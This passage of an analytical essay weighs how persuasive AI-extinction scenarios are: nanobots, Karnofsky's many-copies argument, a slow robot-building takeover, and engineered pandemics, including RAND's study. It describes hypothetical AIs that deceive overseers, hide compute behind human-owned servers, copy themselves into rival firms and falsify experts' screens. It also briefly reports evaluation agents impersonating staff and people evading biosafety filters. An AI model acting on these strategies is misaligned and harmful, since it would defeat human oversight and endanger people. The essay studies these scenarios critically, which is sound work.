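individuals, which is too rarely for selection to favour them. An engineer can put in all five at once.

To show how much room there is to improve on biology, the supplement describes an artificial red blood cell that Freitas designed on paper in 1998. It is a pressure vessel of diamond or sapphire, a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and by his calculation it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. A person with such blood could hold their breath for about four hours. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design might well fail, and claim only that some design could probably do far better than nature's.

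Energy doesn't seem to be an obstacle to hard, self-copying machines. A cube of diamond a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms. Extracting that much carbon from carbon dioxide takes at least 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ joules, and full sunlight delivers about 10⁻⁹ watts to one face of the cube. A perfect machine could therefore collect the energy for a copy of itself in

(1.2 × 10⁻⁷) ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 120 seconds

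and one that wasted 99% of the light would need a little over three hours. The supplement cites a calculation by Freitas that machines of this size, living on sunlight and air, could black out the sky in less than three days. Physics does not obviously forbid it.

The argument becomes less well supported when it combines several properties in one machine. The supplement points out that aircraft carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds and fly more than ten times as fast. But aircraft can't make copies of themselves from food they find, as birds can. Human machines tend to beat living things at one task by giving up other abilities, usually starting with self-replication. A diamondoid bacterium would have to be much tougher than a germ while still doing everything a germ does, including feeding and reproducing in the open air, and everything known to do all this is soft.

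The example may not need diamond's hardness. Yudkowsky wants it because a hard machine could tear through cells. But parasites already get through flesh and ordinary germs kill people, though neither is made of diamond.

The claim that a superintelligence could build such nanotechnology soon is a bigger leap than the claim that the technology is possible. The supplement concedes that a technology can be achievable in principle without being within reach of the first superintelligences. Its "best guess" is that this one would be within their reach, on the grounds that the work is mostly thinking and the testing probably wouldn't take very long.

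A computational physicist writing as titotal disagreed in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 forum post. Nobody can solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for systems of this size, so designers have to approximate, and good simulations can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer. Then someone has to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment failed. An AI that relied on people for this would have to go at their pace. To work without them, it would first need an automated laboratory, which people would have to build, probably over several years.

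titotal also asked Moriarty, the physicist who had tried mechanosynthesis on diamond, whether the scenario was plausible. He answered that we are a "long, long, loooong way" from it, and that nobody had yet assembled even a simple three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe. titotal thought the field was more or less dead, and guessed that at the current rate nanofactories were at least sixty years off. The 2026 experiments that placed carbon on silicon have since revived it. They don't do much for the email story, because they came from specialists with elaborate equipment who had worked on the problem for years.

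One commenter replied that the right comparison was what a million superintelligences could do in a few years, not human progress. The commenter gave about a 50% chance to some kind of very powerful nanofactory, but only about 5% to one made of diamondoid. titotal put diamondoid between 0 and 10%, and was over 95% confident that some self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria is possible. The two largely agreed about diamondoid and what physics allows, but disagreed about how fast the work could go and whether so many superintelligences would exist and cooperate.

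To defend the speed, the commenter also gave the AIs an obedient nation of humans to do their physical work, which is very different from the story about a parcel and an unwitting helper. An AI that already commands a nation has most of the power that the nanotechnology was supposed to give it. titotal pointed out that nanotechnology can't explain humanity's defeat if it arrives afterward.

### Protein folding and AlphaFold

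For years the standard objection was to the first step. A protein is a chain of small molecules, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Critics asked how anyone could know that a superintelligence could predict the folding without "planet-sized supercomputers", as Yudkowsky later paraphrased them. They had some grounds for asking, because the general mathematical form of the problem belongs to a class that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. Defenders replied that real proteins fold without any solution to the general problem, and that the very hard cases might be rare.

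The defenders were right. AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned from protein shapes that biologists had already measured, and by 2020 it could predict new ones with very high accuracy without simulating every atom. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that one hears the objection less since then, "for some odd reason".

The jibe was fair, because a program that nobody would call a superintelligence had solved a problem that people thought might defeat one. The example does need something harder than prediction, since its AI has to design a protein for a given job. But software can now do some of that too, so an objection to this step would sound dated.

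The listener may still not believe the story. Suppose a sceptic in 2015 gave the protein step a 10% chance and all the later steps together a 5% chance. The story as a whole then stood at

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%

If AlphaFold makes the first step certain, the total probability rises tenfold, to 5%. An honest sceptic should admit the increase, but still thinks the story is very probably false. They can now object to the later steps, which were already the weaker ones, though to a believer this looks like moving the goalposts.

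The episode should also make the sceptic a little less sure of their other instincts about what is too hard for an AI. It is hard to say how much less, because people on the other side have made bad guesses too. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky thought molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

### A phrase that nobody could look up

titotal searched for "diamondoid bacteria" on Google Scholar, which covers academic work, and found nothing. An ordinary search turned up a handful of pages, all by Yudkowsky or by people quoting him. The earliest was a tweet of his from September 2021. titotal supposed that he had coined the phrase to make nanobots feel more real, and thought this very unwise. The phrase sounds like an established scientific term, so a listener who looks it up and finds nothing will conclude that the speaker is making things up.

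Others objected that Yudkowsky had invented only the name. Drexler's followers had been writing about diamondoid machines for decades, and Freitas had already discussed airborne replicators made almost entirely of elements found in air. This is true, but it makes the choice of words look worse, because the phrase led curious listeners away from the existing literature.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of effective altruism, cited the phrase as a reason to dismiss AI risk altogether and called it "patently ridiculous". The evidence doesn't support going that far. titotal, who had looked into the technology much more closely, said in the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* that the post examined one proposed method and was not meant to debunk AI risk as a whole. The general argument is no weaker if a lower-bound example fails. But Yudkowsky had presented this example as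 the one with the most detailed analysis behind it, so listeners will naturally judge the rest by it.

The phrase failed with some sympathetic listeners too. In a May 2023 essay, Joe Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote that when he first heard about the danger, at a picnic ten years earlier, he laughed and asked if it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later took the argument seriously but still couldn't feel it. Nuclear war made him think of charred cities, and pandemics of hazmat suits and body bags. For AI he could think only of "um … nano-bots?", which he had trouble imagining. He once asked a passer-by in the kitchen of an Oxford research institute how he should picture the AI killing people, and the passer-by answered "whirling knives". He lists diamondoid bacteria with the knives as examples of what he calls the "unreality" of talk about the future.

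Carlsmith used to treat this feeling as evidence that his reasoning might be wrong. He now gives it less weight, because he has felt surprised by things he had already predicted. For example, he expected language models to improve quickly but was still startled when he used a new one. He compares this to a young man who goes to war knowing that some of his friends will die, but doesn't really expect it until it happens. This seems a good reason not to reject a danger just because it is hard to picture, though it isn't a reason to believe in the nanobots. Oddly, the nanobot example didn't help Carlsmith see what the argument meant, even though a concrete story is supposed to do that for people who accept an argument in the abstract.

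Some of the people who spread the example knew that it could backfire. In 2022 somebody entered the email story from Yudkowsky's chapter in a prize competition for short arguments about AI safety. The entrant warned that technology executives, machine-learning researchers and perhaps policymakers would find it "very bizarre", and recommended it only where a good opportunity clearly arose, such as with people who already had some experience of futurism. This is one person's judgement and nobody seems to have tested it. But it fits with how Yudkowsky introduced *AGI Ruin*, which he addressed to readers who already knew the basic arguments, though the story later spread to people who didn't.

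### From "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded"

Yudkowsky replied under titotal's post that he had mostly switched to saying "covalently bonded" bacteria because "diamondoid" made people "panic" about the lack of any known way to build diamond mechanically. A covalent bond is a strong link in which two atoms share electrons.

titotal thought the new term was even worse. Covalent bonds are the commonest kind in organic chemistry, so every living bacterium is full of them and the phrase doesn't pick out anything new. It also gives a curious reader nothing to search for. Another commenter suggested saying "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing", and titotal much preferred that, because it conveyed what Yudkowsky believed without sounding like a term from a textbook.

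Yudkowsky had a point that his argument doesn't need diamond in particular, since some other tough material would do. But the people who panicked had noticed a real gap. He treated it as a problem of wording, when it was at least partly a problem of evidence that a change of name doesn't fix.

A few weeks later, titotal collected Yudkowsky's statements about proteins from the previous fifteen years or so. In several, Yudkowsky said that "static cling" holds proteins together, whereas better machines would use covalent bonds. But covalent bonds already link a protein's chain from end to end. The weaker attractions mainly hold the chain in its folded shape, and in some proteins covalent bonds help with that too. Weak bonds are also useful because they let an enzyme release the molecule it has bound.

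Yudkowsky replied that a structure is only as strong as its weakest link, so steel beams joined with Scotch tape are only as strong as the tape. He was trying to counter a common intuition that living things have to be soft. He wanted people to see that flesh is weaker than diamond for a mechanical reason, and that something could therefore move and reproduce without being weak. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, a response by another forum user, objected that "strength" covers several different properties. A large diamond crystal, for example, withstands a blow less well than some protein materials.

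A protein engineer thought the static cling comparison was factually false but captured something important about how proteins behave. A commenter with a chemistry degree thought Yudkowsky had most likely misunderstood the chemistry. Yudkowsky withdrew one statement, that biology "sticks to" ionic bonds and static cling, because the bonds in wood are a clear counterexample.

titotal worried most about the effect on the audience. Anyone who knows some chemistry will hear "covalently bonded equivalents of biology", spot the mistake and stop listening, while people who can't tell will stay. titotal called such errors "gullibility filters". If that is right, they also mislead the speaker. After a few years most of the people still in the room are the ones who never had the knowledge to object, and the story seems to be going down well.

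When titotal offered a more accurate comparison, Yudkowsky replied that the extra detail added nothing to an explanation of how people would die. In response, titotal gave a two-sentence version, which said that proteins are long chains that fold up and stay in place through a variety of forces, some of them weak, while Drexler's machines could be dense crystals with no weak links. This is hardly longer than the static cling version, and a chemist could accept it.

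The 2025 supplement to If Anyone Builds It still compares the forces between proteins to static cling. But it also explains that protein chains have covalent backbones, and it discusses bone, wood and fingernails as exceptions to the rule that living things use weak bonds. The chemistry is much better than in the TED talk, though it now supports a side argument, because the book's takeover story doesn't involve nanotechnology.

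## Karnofsky's argument without superintelligence or new weapons

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to explain the danger without relying on nanobots. He had noticed that many people find the idea of AI going to war with humans "comical and wild". In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he briefly repeats the usual argument, in which a superintelligence manipulates people and invents overpowering weapons. He then argues that the danger doesn't depend on any of this, because AIs no cleverer than capable humans could win if there were enough of them.

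Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity. He sets aside the question of motive and considers only whether the AIs would succeed. He defines success as being able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so he is not claiming that extinction is certain.

The AI in his example has no body but can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training it takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained it could run a great many copies. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run a single copy for

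10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

or 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Copies don't sleep either. If they worked at human speed around the clock, they would put in as many hours as 1.3 billion people with full-time jobs. Karnofsky expects them to earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it, until there are billions.

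Karnofsky also shared the post from his blog, Cold Takes, on a forum for effective altruists. A reader there objected that a company might spend 99% of its budget on training the AI and have almost nothing left for running copies. Karnofsky replied that once the AI had proved valuable, investors would probably invest at least as much again.

### The estimate against how companies run AI in 2026

No known training run has come close to 10³⁰ operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶. That is 2,000 times smaller, but such runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, growing 2,000-fold would take just under five years.

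Companies also run existing models while they develop new ones, whereas the calculation suggests that they train a model on all their chips and then switch the chips to running copies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between research and serving users. Much of the research share probably went on experiments, as it had the year before. A large population of AIs is therefore already at work when a new model arrives, and it can be counted more directly.

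Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute uses about 240,000 tokens in a working day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But on software tasks, the model used far more tokens than that to match a day of human work, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI's final estimate was 7 million workers, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million, counting only tasks that AI could already do. Applying Karnofsky's method to the same hardware gives about 1.2 million.

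A year later, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million advanced agents at once. Karnofsky's figure of 300 million was therefore not far-fetched, though it covered only one developer's copies, while Epoch AI's covered what all the chips could run.

The number at any one company could be much smaller at first. Many recent models get their best results by doing more computing while they work on a task. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that if a human-level AI needs a hundred times more computing per task, a company can run only 1% as many copies. Karnofsky's 300 million would shrink to 3 million. Ord adds that the first such systems might cost more than human workers, which would give people time to study them. That time might be short. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of performance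 has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, a rate that would offset a hundredfold increase in cost in less than two years.

AI systems do not yet have the ability this argument assumes. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Doubling the number of copies may also fail to double what they achieve. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two factories make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams may make the same discovery. This limits the plan to invent better technology more than the plan to earn money, since a million copies can do a million separate jobs.

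### From many copies to a headquarters

Karnofsky argues that the AIs would look for an "AI headquarters", where they could safely run servers and factories, because people could still switch off the data centres. They might recruit people through deception, threats or honest promises of better treatment later. These allies would rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the authorities would see only human property. Or the AIs might make a company's servers appear busy with the company's work while using them for something else. If they already operated a country's drones, they might defend some territory or make a deal with its government.

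Most of the AIs would behave well in the meantime, much as rebels avoid hopeless attacks while waiting for a real chance. The headquarters would earn money, expand and build robots. When it was strong enough, AIs elsewhere would join in, and people would struggle to use their own servers and machines.

Karnofsky is least specific about the final attack. The AIs might build huge amounts of military equipment, disable everyone else's, or develop very powerful weapons, including biological ones. His argument doesn't depend on any one of these examples. This makes it harder to refute, but a listener who asks exactly how the AIs would win still gets only "it would find a way" for the last step.

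Coordination among the AIs is probably a bigger assumption than the number of copies. Readers on the forum asked why AIs built for different purposes would share a goal, and suggested that conflict among them might give humans time to act. Karnofsky replied that he saw no clear answer, but that AIs developed by very similar processes might well have more in common with one another than with humans. This is most plausible for copies of a single model. If rival companies' models sided with their owners, the rebelling AIs would lose much of their advantage in numbers.

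He also expected people to keep using AIs despite occasionally catching them misbehaving. Epoch AI reported a similar incident in November 2026. Agents in another organisation's safety evaluation had probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, though they reached no private data. Such incidents fit his story, but they would also happen if AIs never rebelled.

### A boring defeat

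*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 forum post, assumes a superintelligence but no unfamiliar weapons. Skynet is the AI in the *Terminator* films. Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged machines at an Iranian nuclear plant while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong.

In the post's story, an AI company relies on an AI adviser that its staff don't really understand. The adviser keeps supplying technical advances and secretly installs copies of itself at rival companies. It persuades one of those companies to build useful robots. Rival countries put the robots into their factories and armies because they are afraid of falling behind. Eventually the adviser controls what human experts see on their screens, and ordinary drones or a disease would be enough to kill humanity.

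The post argues that humanity's defeat would be "downright boring" and compares it to the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, who lost to ordinary attacks and sieges by an enemy with a few large advantages. It adds that humans have wiped out 80% of chimpanzees in about a century, without trying and even though killing them is illegal.

Readers disagreed about whether this version sounded less like science fiction. One newcomer, who had found the talk of paperclips "other worldly", appreciated an argument they could follow. Another reader called both this version and Yudkowsky's nanotechnology "far too fairy tale like". A third worried that detailed stories of extermination would put off people who were already doubtful, and preferred to point out how easily a pandemic or a war disrupts global production. These are a few comments on a website about AI risk, so they are weak evidence of what the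 general public would think, but they suggest that a story without nanobots can still sound like fiction.

### The maintenance problem

*Stuxnet, not Skynet* argues that killing people would be easy compared with automating the economy. Unlike people, an AI can't survive without electricity. Its chips need constant power and cooling, so it depends on workers who repair the cooling systems, run the power stations and mend the grid. Chips also wear out, and replacing them takes factories, refined materials and mines. An AI that killed everyone before it could replace these workers would soon shut down too. Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026 that such AIs "would be taking themselves down with us".

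Listeners may not notice this problem in Yudkowsky's story because his nanotechnology solves it. Machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air don't need a power station. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that their speed and secrecy also help the story. Ordinary robots can eventually make an AI independent of people, but building them takes much longer and is far easier to see.

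The same post therefore tells a slower story. An AI gains power in one country, perhaps as the secret adviser to a human leader. It then builds robots that build more robots, partly underground, until they can run something comparable to the whole world economy. It attacks other countries only after that, with a combination of existing kinds of weapons. The author guesses that the construction might take about a year, and admits that the AI would be most exposed to attack then.

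A year seems very short. Suppose the world makes 10,000 humanoid robots a year, which is roughly the present scale. Thirteen doublings would raise that to

10,000 × 2¹³ ≈ 82 million a year

If production doubles every year, this takes thirteen years. To fit it into one year, production would have to double every four weeks, and the chip factories would have to keep up.

Forecasters disagree widely about when AIs could manage without people. In the published debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AIs, but thinks it more likely than not that AIs could do without people within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics, gives this less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

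Lee mainly argues that people will still be needed for the last 1% of each job, even if robots do nearly everything else at, say, a mine in Chile. Humanoid robots also have clumsy hands and may need frequent repairs, while a human body can work for decades. And much of what keeps a chip factory running isn't written down. Lee thinks restarting the factories could take decades if everyone in the industry vanished, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra answers that companies have good commercial reasons to train AIs on this knowledge, and that much more capable AIs could work out the rest by trial and error. They disagree mainly about how fast physical work can be automated, and both have limited evidence.

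An AI that didn't care about its own survival could ignore the maintenance problem. An AI could also take control and keep people alive to do the work. Lee imagines people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do, though he hopes they would refuse. Cotra thinks the number of people needed is very important, because an AI that depends on a few thousand might manage with those it can coerce or win over. Karnofsky's argument allows for this, since he counts enslavement as defeat. But it answers a listener who asked how AI would *kill* everyone less directly, because the AI first takes control and the deaths come later, if at all.

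Cotra also suggests that AIs might skip the robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which the interviewer called "classic nanobots." Nanobots let a storyteller skip the slow work of building robots, and an AI in a hurry would have the same reason to want them.

### Familiar steps and the reply that people would notice

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic and takes the risks seriously himself, complains that some prominent warnings in 2023 and 2024 used "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction". Karnofsky's version avoids most of this language, although he compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who attack civilisation over the internet. His story involves bribes, rented servers and factory robots, which most people understand well enough to argue about without knowing any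 chemistry. It is also more probable because it doesn't require superintelligence or nanotechnology.

Karnofsky thinks a superintelligence would be even more dangerous, but his example can't show how, because its AIs win by sheer numbers. They resemble a large hostile country, and people already know something about watching and deterring hostile countries.

The slower pace also gives people a chance to resist. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but notes that in revolutions people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see an opportunity. A reader answered that revolutions divide a population, whereas nearly everyone would have a reason to oppose the AIs. The best reply is that in the slow scenario, people would willingly build most of the robots, because robots are profitable, and might see nothing alarming until the AIs could do without people. That seems plausible for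 the factories, but less convincing for a hidden headquarters or a secret takeover of a country, where one early discovery could ruin the plan.

A critic of *Stuxnet, not Skynet* argued that if the AI needs robot factories, drones and laboratories, governments could control those and leave the AI itself alone. The reply would presumably be that a superintelligence could deceive whoever was in control. But then the story depends on superhuman ability again, which doubters find hardest to accept.

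Noah Smith, an economics blogger and one of the sceptics the post set out to answer, has since become more worried. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), he says he had overlooked that language models could write and run software as well as talk. That ability changed his mind after a plainer story apparently had not. His greatest fear is now that a terrorist will use AI to create new viruses. He also imagines an AI disabling the software in farm machinery, so that people starve, but he doesn't rank this among his greatest fears because a rival company's AI could probably repair the damage. He still thinks a robot takeover, the step with the least evidence behind it, is some way off, since an AI would first need an automated chain from mines to chips to robots.

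## The engineered pandemic and RAND's test of it

A terrorist with a new virus, now Smith's greatest fear, is much easier to picture than a robot takeover. An engineered pandemic is an outbreak of a pathogen that someone designed or altered to do harm. Most people alive remember COVID-19. Several governments built biological weapons in the twentieth century, and the international Biological Weapons Convention has banned them since 1975. So someone who suggests that a misaligned AI could kill people with a disease doesn't have to explain an unfamiliar technology first.

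Some writers remind readers of COVID-19. The biologist Roger Brent, writing with Greg McKelvey and Jason Matheny of RAND, called the coronavirus "an unthinking adversary", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The threat of biological conflict is rising. Are we prepared?* (2024). They asked readers to imagine what a thinking adversary might design. In the worst case, they wrote, the death toll might exceed that of the Black Death, which killed one in three Europeans.

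But COVID-19 killed less than 1% of humanity, as Walsh points out in his CNA commentary, and a disease that killed a third of the people now alive would still leave about 5.5 billion. People find the example credible partly because they remember 2020, which is good evidence that a disease can fill hospitals and close borders but hardly any evidence that one could kill everyone.

Familiarity may also make the danger less frightening. In *AI could possibly end humanity*, Broad and Metz quote James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, as saying that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. If he is right, a speaker who replaces nanobots with a virus may be more believable but alarm people somewhat less.

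### A comparison that gave no mechanism

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. The letter raised the prospect of "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace us. Two months later, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, hundreds of prominent people signed a much plainer, one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They said that the whole world should give priority to preventing AI from causing human extinction, just as it should for pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers on that scale.

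The sentence didn't explain how AI could kill everyone, which presumably made it easier for people with different views to sign. It mentioned pandemics and nuclear war to show how much attention the problem deserved. The signatories didn't claim that AI was as likely as either to kill everyone, although ControlAI's *Extinction from AI*, a campaign page, presents the sentence as a warning of an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war".

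Comparing AI to two dangers that people already accept can also lead them to notice the difference. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led RAND's study, responds to the signatories' sentence by calling pandemics and nuclear war "real, tangible concerns", more so for him than AI doom. His team then examined three ways AI could cause extinction, and two of them were pandemics and nuclear war, which the signatories had offered only as comparisons.

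### What AI companies look for

Several AI companies test whether their models have biological knowledge that an attacker could misuse, and government institutes in Britain and the United States run such tests too. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with only basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Neither company had shown that a novice could make such a weapon with its model's help.

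An AI's test score is hard to translate into a level of danger. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes much disagreement among experts about how seriously to take the threat, especially from people acting alone. It proposes a simple risk model that combines historical cases with expert estimates. Anyone using it has to assume how many more science graduates could make a pathogen with an AI's help and whether the AI would also help them plan an attack, because the AI's test score doesn't establish either.

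In September 2026 Anthropic said that researchers had used Claude for experiments that could have made bird flu and chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more dangerous, and that some had tried to get round the safeguards or hide the purpose of their work, according to The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with a chikungunya proposal but acknowledged that such research could also lead to better vaccines. A company that sees only the request can't always tell what the research is for.

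### The sixteen viruses

In 2026 the press could also cite a laboratory result. Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research non-profit, had used AI to write the complete genomes of working viruses. They released a first version of their paper in September 2025, and *Science* published it in the summer of 2026.

All of the viruses are bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. The team used two AI models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, that learn patterns in genetic sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. As a template they took ΦX174, a well-studied virus with only 11 genes that infects the gut bacterium *E. coli*. They built 285 of the designs in the laboratory, according to Xataka's *La IA ha creado un virus que la naturaleza no había creado*, and 16 of them worked:

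16 ÷ 285 ≈ 5.6%

Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reports that some of the 16 outperformed the natural virus in lab dishes. A mixture of them also overcame three strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to the natural virus. The team hopes such mixtures will one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

The experiment did not produce a virus that infects people or show that AI could design one, according to International Business Times' *AI Creates 16 Brand-New Viral Genomes Never Seen in Nature*, which adds that nobody has tested the viruses as a treatment in patients. The researchers had excluded viruses that infect complex organisms from the relevant training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, finds no published study in which anyone used AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and then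 showed that it worked. It also concludes that turning a design into a physical result is getting easier, partly because laboratories are automating more of the work.

People disagree about how new the 16 viruses are. Xataka reports that each has between 67 and 392 mutations compared with its closest natural relative, and that one might count as a new species. But the genome of ΦX174 is about 5,400 letters long, so even the most altered virus differs from its relative at only around 7% of positions. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026), eukaryote, a blogger with some academic background in bacteriophages, answers "not really". eukaryote compares the result to a language model trained on many copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner* that, given the opening line, produces a slightly different poem about a man and an albatross. eukaryote still asks researchers to stop while they are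 ahead.

People left out much of this when they used the result as an example of how AI could kill everyone. Walsh writes that the experiment made the risk of bioweapons more concrete, but he doesn't mention that the viruses infect only bacteria. Kovac, in *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, explains what they infect but still opens with the possibility of "immense danger to human health". The fear is about what somebody might do next. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University, praised the team for restricting the training data but warned that other people could partly undo the restriction. They said that nobody yet knows how easily or to what extent.

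Walsh also worried that the researchers had simply sent their sequences to a mail-order laboratory. That is close to the first step of Yudkowsky's email story, so a listener can no longer object that nobody would fill such an order. The rest of the experiment supports the story less. Of the 285 designs, 269 failed, even though the researchers started from a known virus with 11 genes. They found the 16 that worked by testing all 285 in a laboratory, which an AI with a week and an unwitting helper could not easily do.

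### How the subject changes to terrorists

The company tests and the bacteriophage experiment are evidence about misuse, which is harm that people do with AI's help. Hubinger and MIRI worry mainly about an AI that pursues its own goals. A listener who asks how such an AI would kill everyone and hears "a pandemic" can easily think of terrorists instead.

The press often makes the same switch. Axios distinguishes people who turn AI into a weapon from people who lose control of it, but its explainer discusses biological weapons in terms of "bad actors". The Straits Times has runaway AI agents in its headline, but the first threat it describes is bioterrorism by people. The panel in RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024) shifted in the same way. Asked for the biggest risks from AI, one panellist chose the slow decay of institutions and another the concentration of wealth. Jeff Alstott said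 that the return of smallpox kept him up at night, because "bad actors" could now get knowledge that few people used to have.

In October 2026 a commission of health experts convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* ranked threats to humanity for the rest of the century. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that the commission found 17 leading threats and thought two of them, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, could cause extinction. Loss of control comes last among the pathways it describes for AI. Listing it under malicious use is odd, since an AI that acts against everyone's wishes, including its owner's, is not being used maliciously by anybody.

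Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Broad and Metz that he would worry far more about a virus escaping from a laboratory than about an AI escaping from one. He treats these as separate dangers, but in a takeover scenario the AI makes the virus. A speaker who mentions a virus to get Etzioni's attention may only confirm his view that AI is the lesser problem.

The difference matters because the remedies differ. A company can reduce misuse by training its model to refuse dangerous requests and by banning the people who make them. Both measures work only if the model does what the company wants. If the model itself is trying to cause harm, filtering its users' questions won't prevent it. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes nine strategies that RAND proposed in August against people who might use AI to design and release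 a biological weapon. A listener persuaded by the pandemic example might reasonably support all nine and still see no reason to slow down work on superintelligence.

Better disease surveillance and faster vaccines would help whether a person or an AI started the outbreak. Misuse is also a serious danger, and there is more evidence for it than for an AI takeover. But the pandemic example is misleading when a speaker uses evidence of misuse to support a claim about an AI's own goals.

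### RAND's three routes to extinction

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Vermeer worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They then tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate to kill every human being, since a collapse of civilisation would not count as extinction.

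This is a sensible way for sceptics to test their own view, though it requires strong proof. One conclusive scenario would refute the hypothesis, but if the team found none, the chance of extinction could still be 1% or 20%, because a scenario can be quite likely without being conclusive.

The team found nuclear war the least promising route. The world has a little over 12,000 warheads. Vermeer writes that an AI that fired all of them would probably still leave survivors, even after a nuclear winter, in which soot blocks sunlight and crops fail. The explosions could not reach everybody. They would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. The team considered three ways an AI might cause such a war. A government could give it a part in launch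 decisions, it could deceive the people who make them, or it could break into the systems itself. In the team's view, safeguards on command and control make this impossible at present, though that could change if governments let AI into the decision.

With disease the difficulty is the last few survivors. Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, while a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A slightly fuller calculation is

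survivors = N × (1 − r × f)

where N is the world's population, r is the share of people the disease reaches and f is the share of those who die. With 8.2 billion people, a disease that reaches everyone and kills 99.99% leaves 820,000. One that kills every person it infects but misses one person in a thousand leaves 8.2 million. The second disease is deadlier but leaves ten times as many people alive, because it doesn't reach everybody.

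Vermeer's team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone infected, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. But some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and isolation works as well against several diseases as against one. The AI would have to find these communities and kill them in some other way. The team could not say whether extinction was likely. It concluded that "we cannot rule out the possibility", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

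The third route is malicious geoengineering, a deliberate attempt to overheat the planet. Vermeer thinks ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. He writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this route "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of the team's hypothesis.

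Physically, this route would leave the fewest survivors, but the AI's part in it is the least clear. Making 300 million tonnes of gas over twenty years would mean making 15 million tonnes a year, and an industry that large would be hard to hide from international monitoring. RAND's team admitted that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental" in causing such heating. Hardly anyone uses this example to persuade the public, perhaps because a plot to heat the planet with secret factories sounds like a film.

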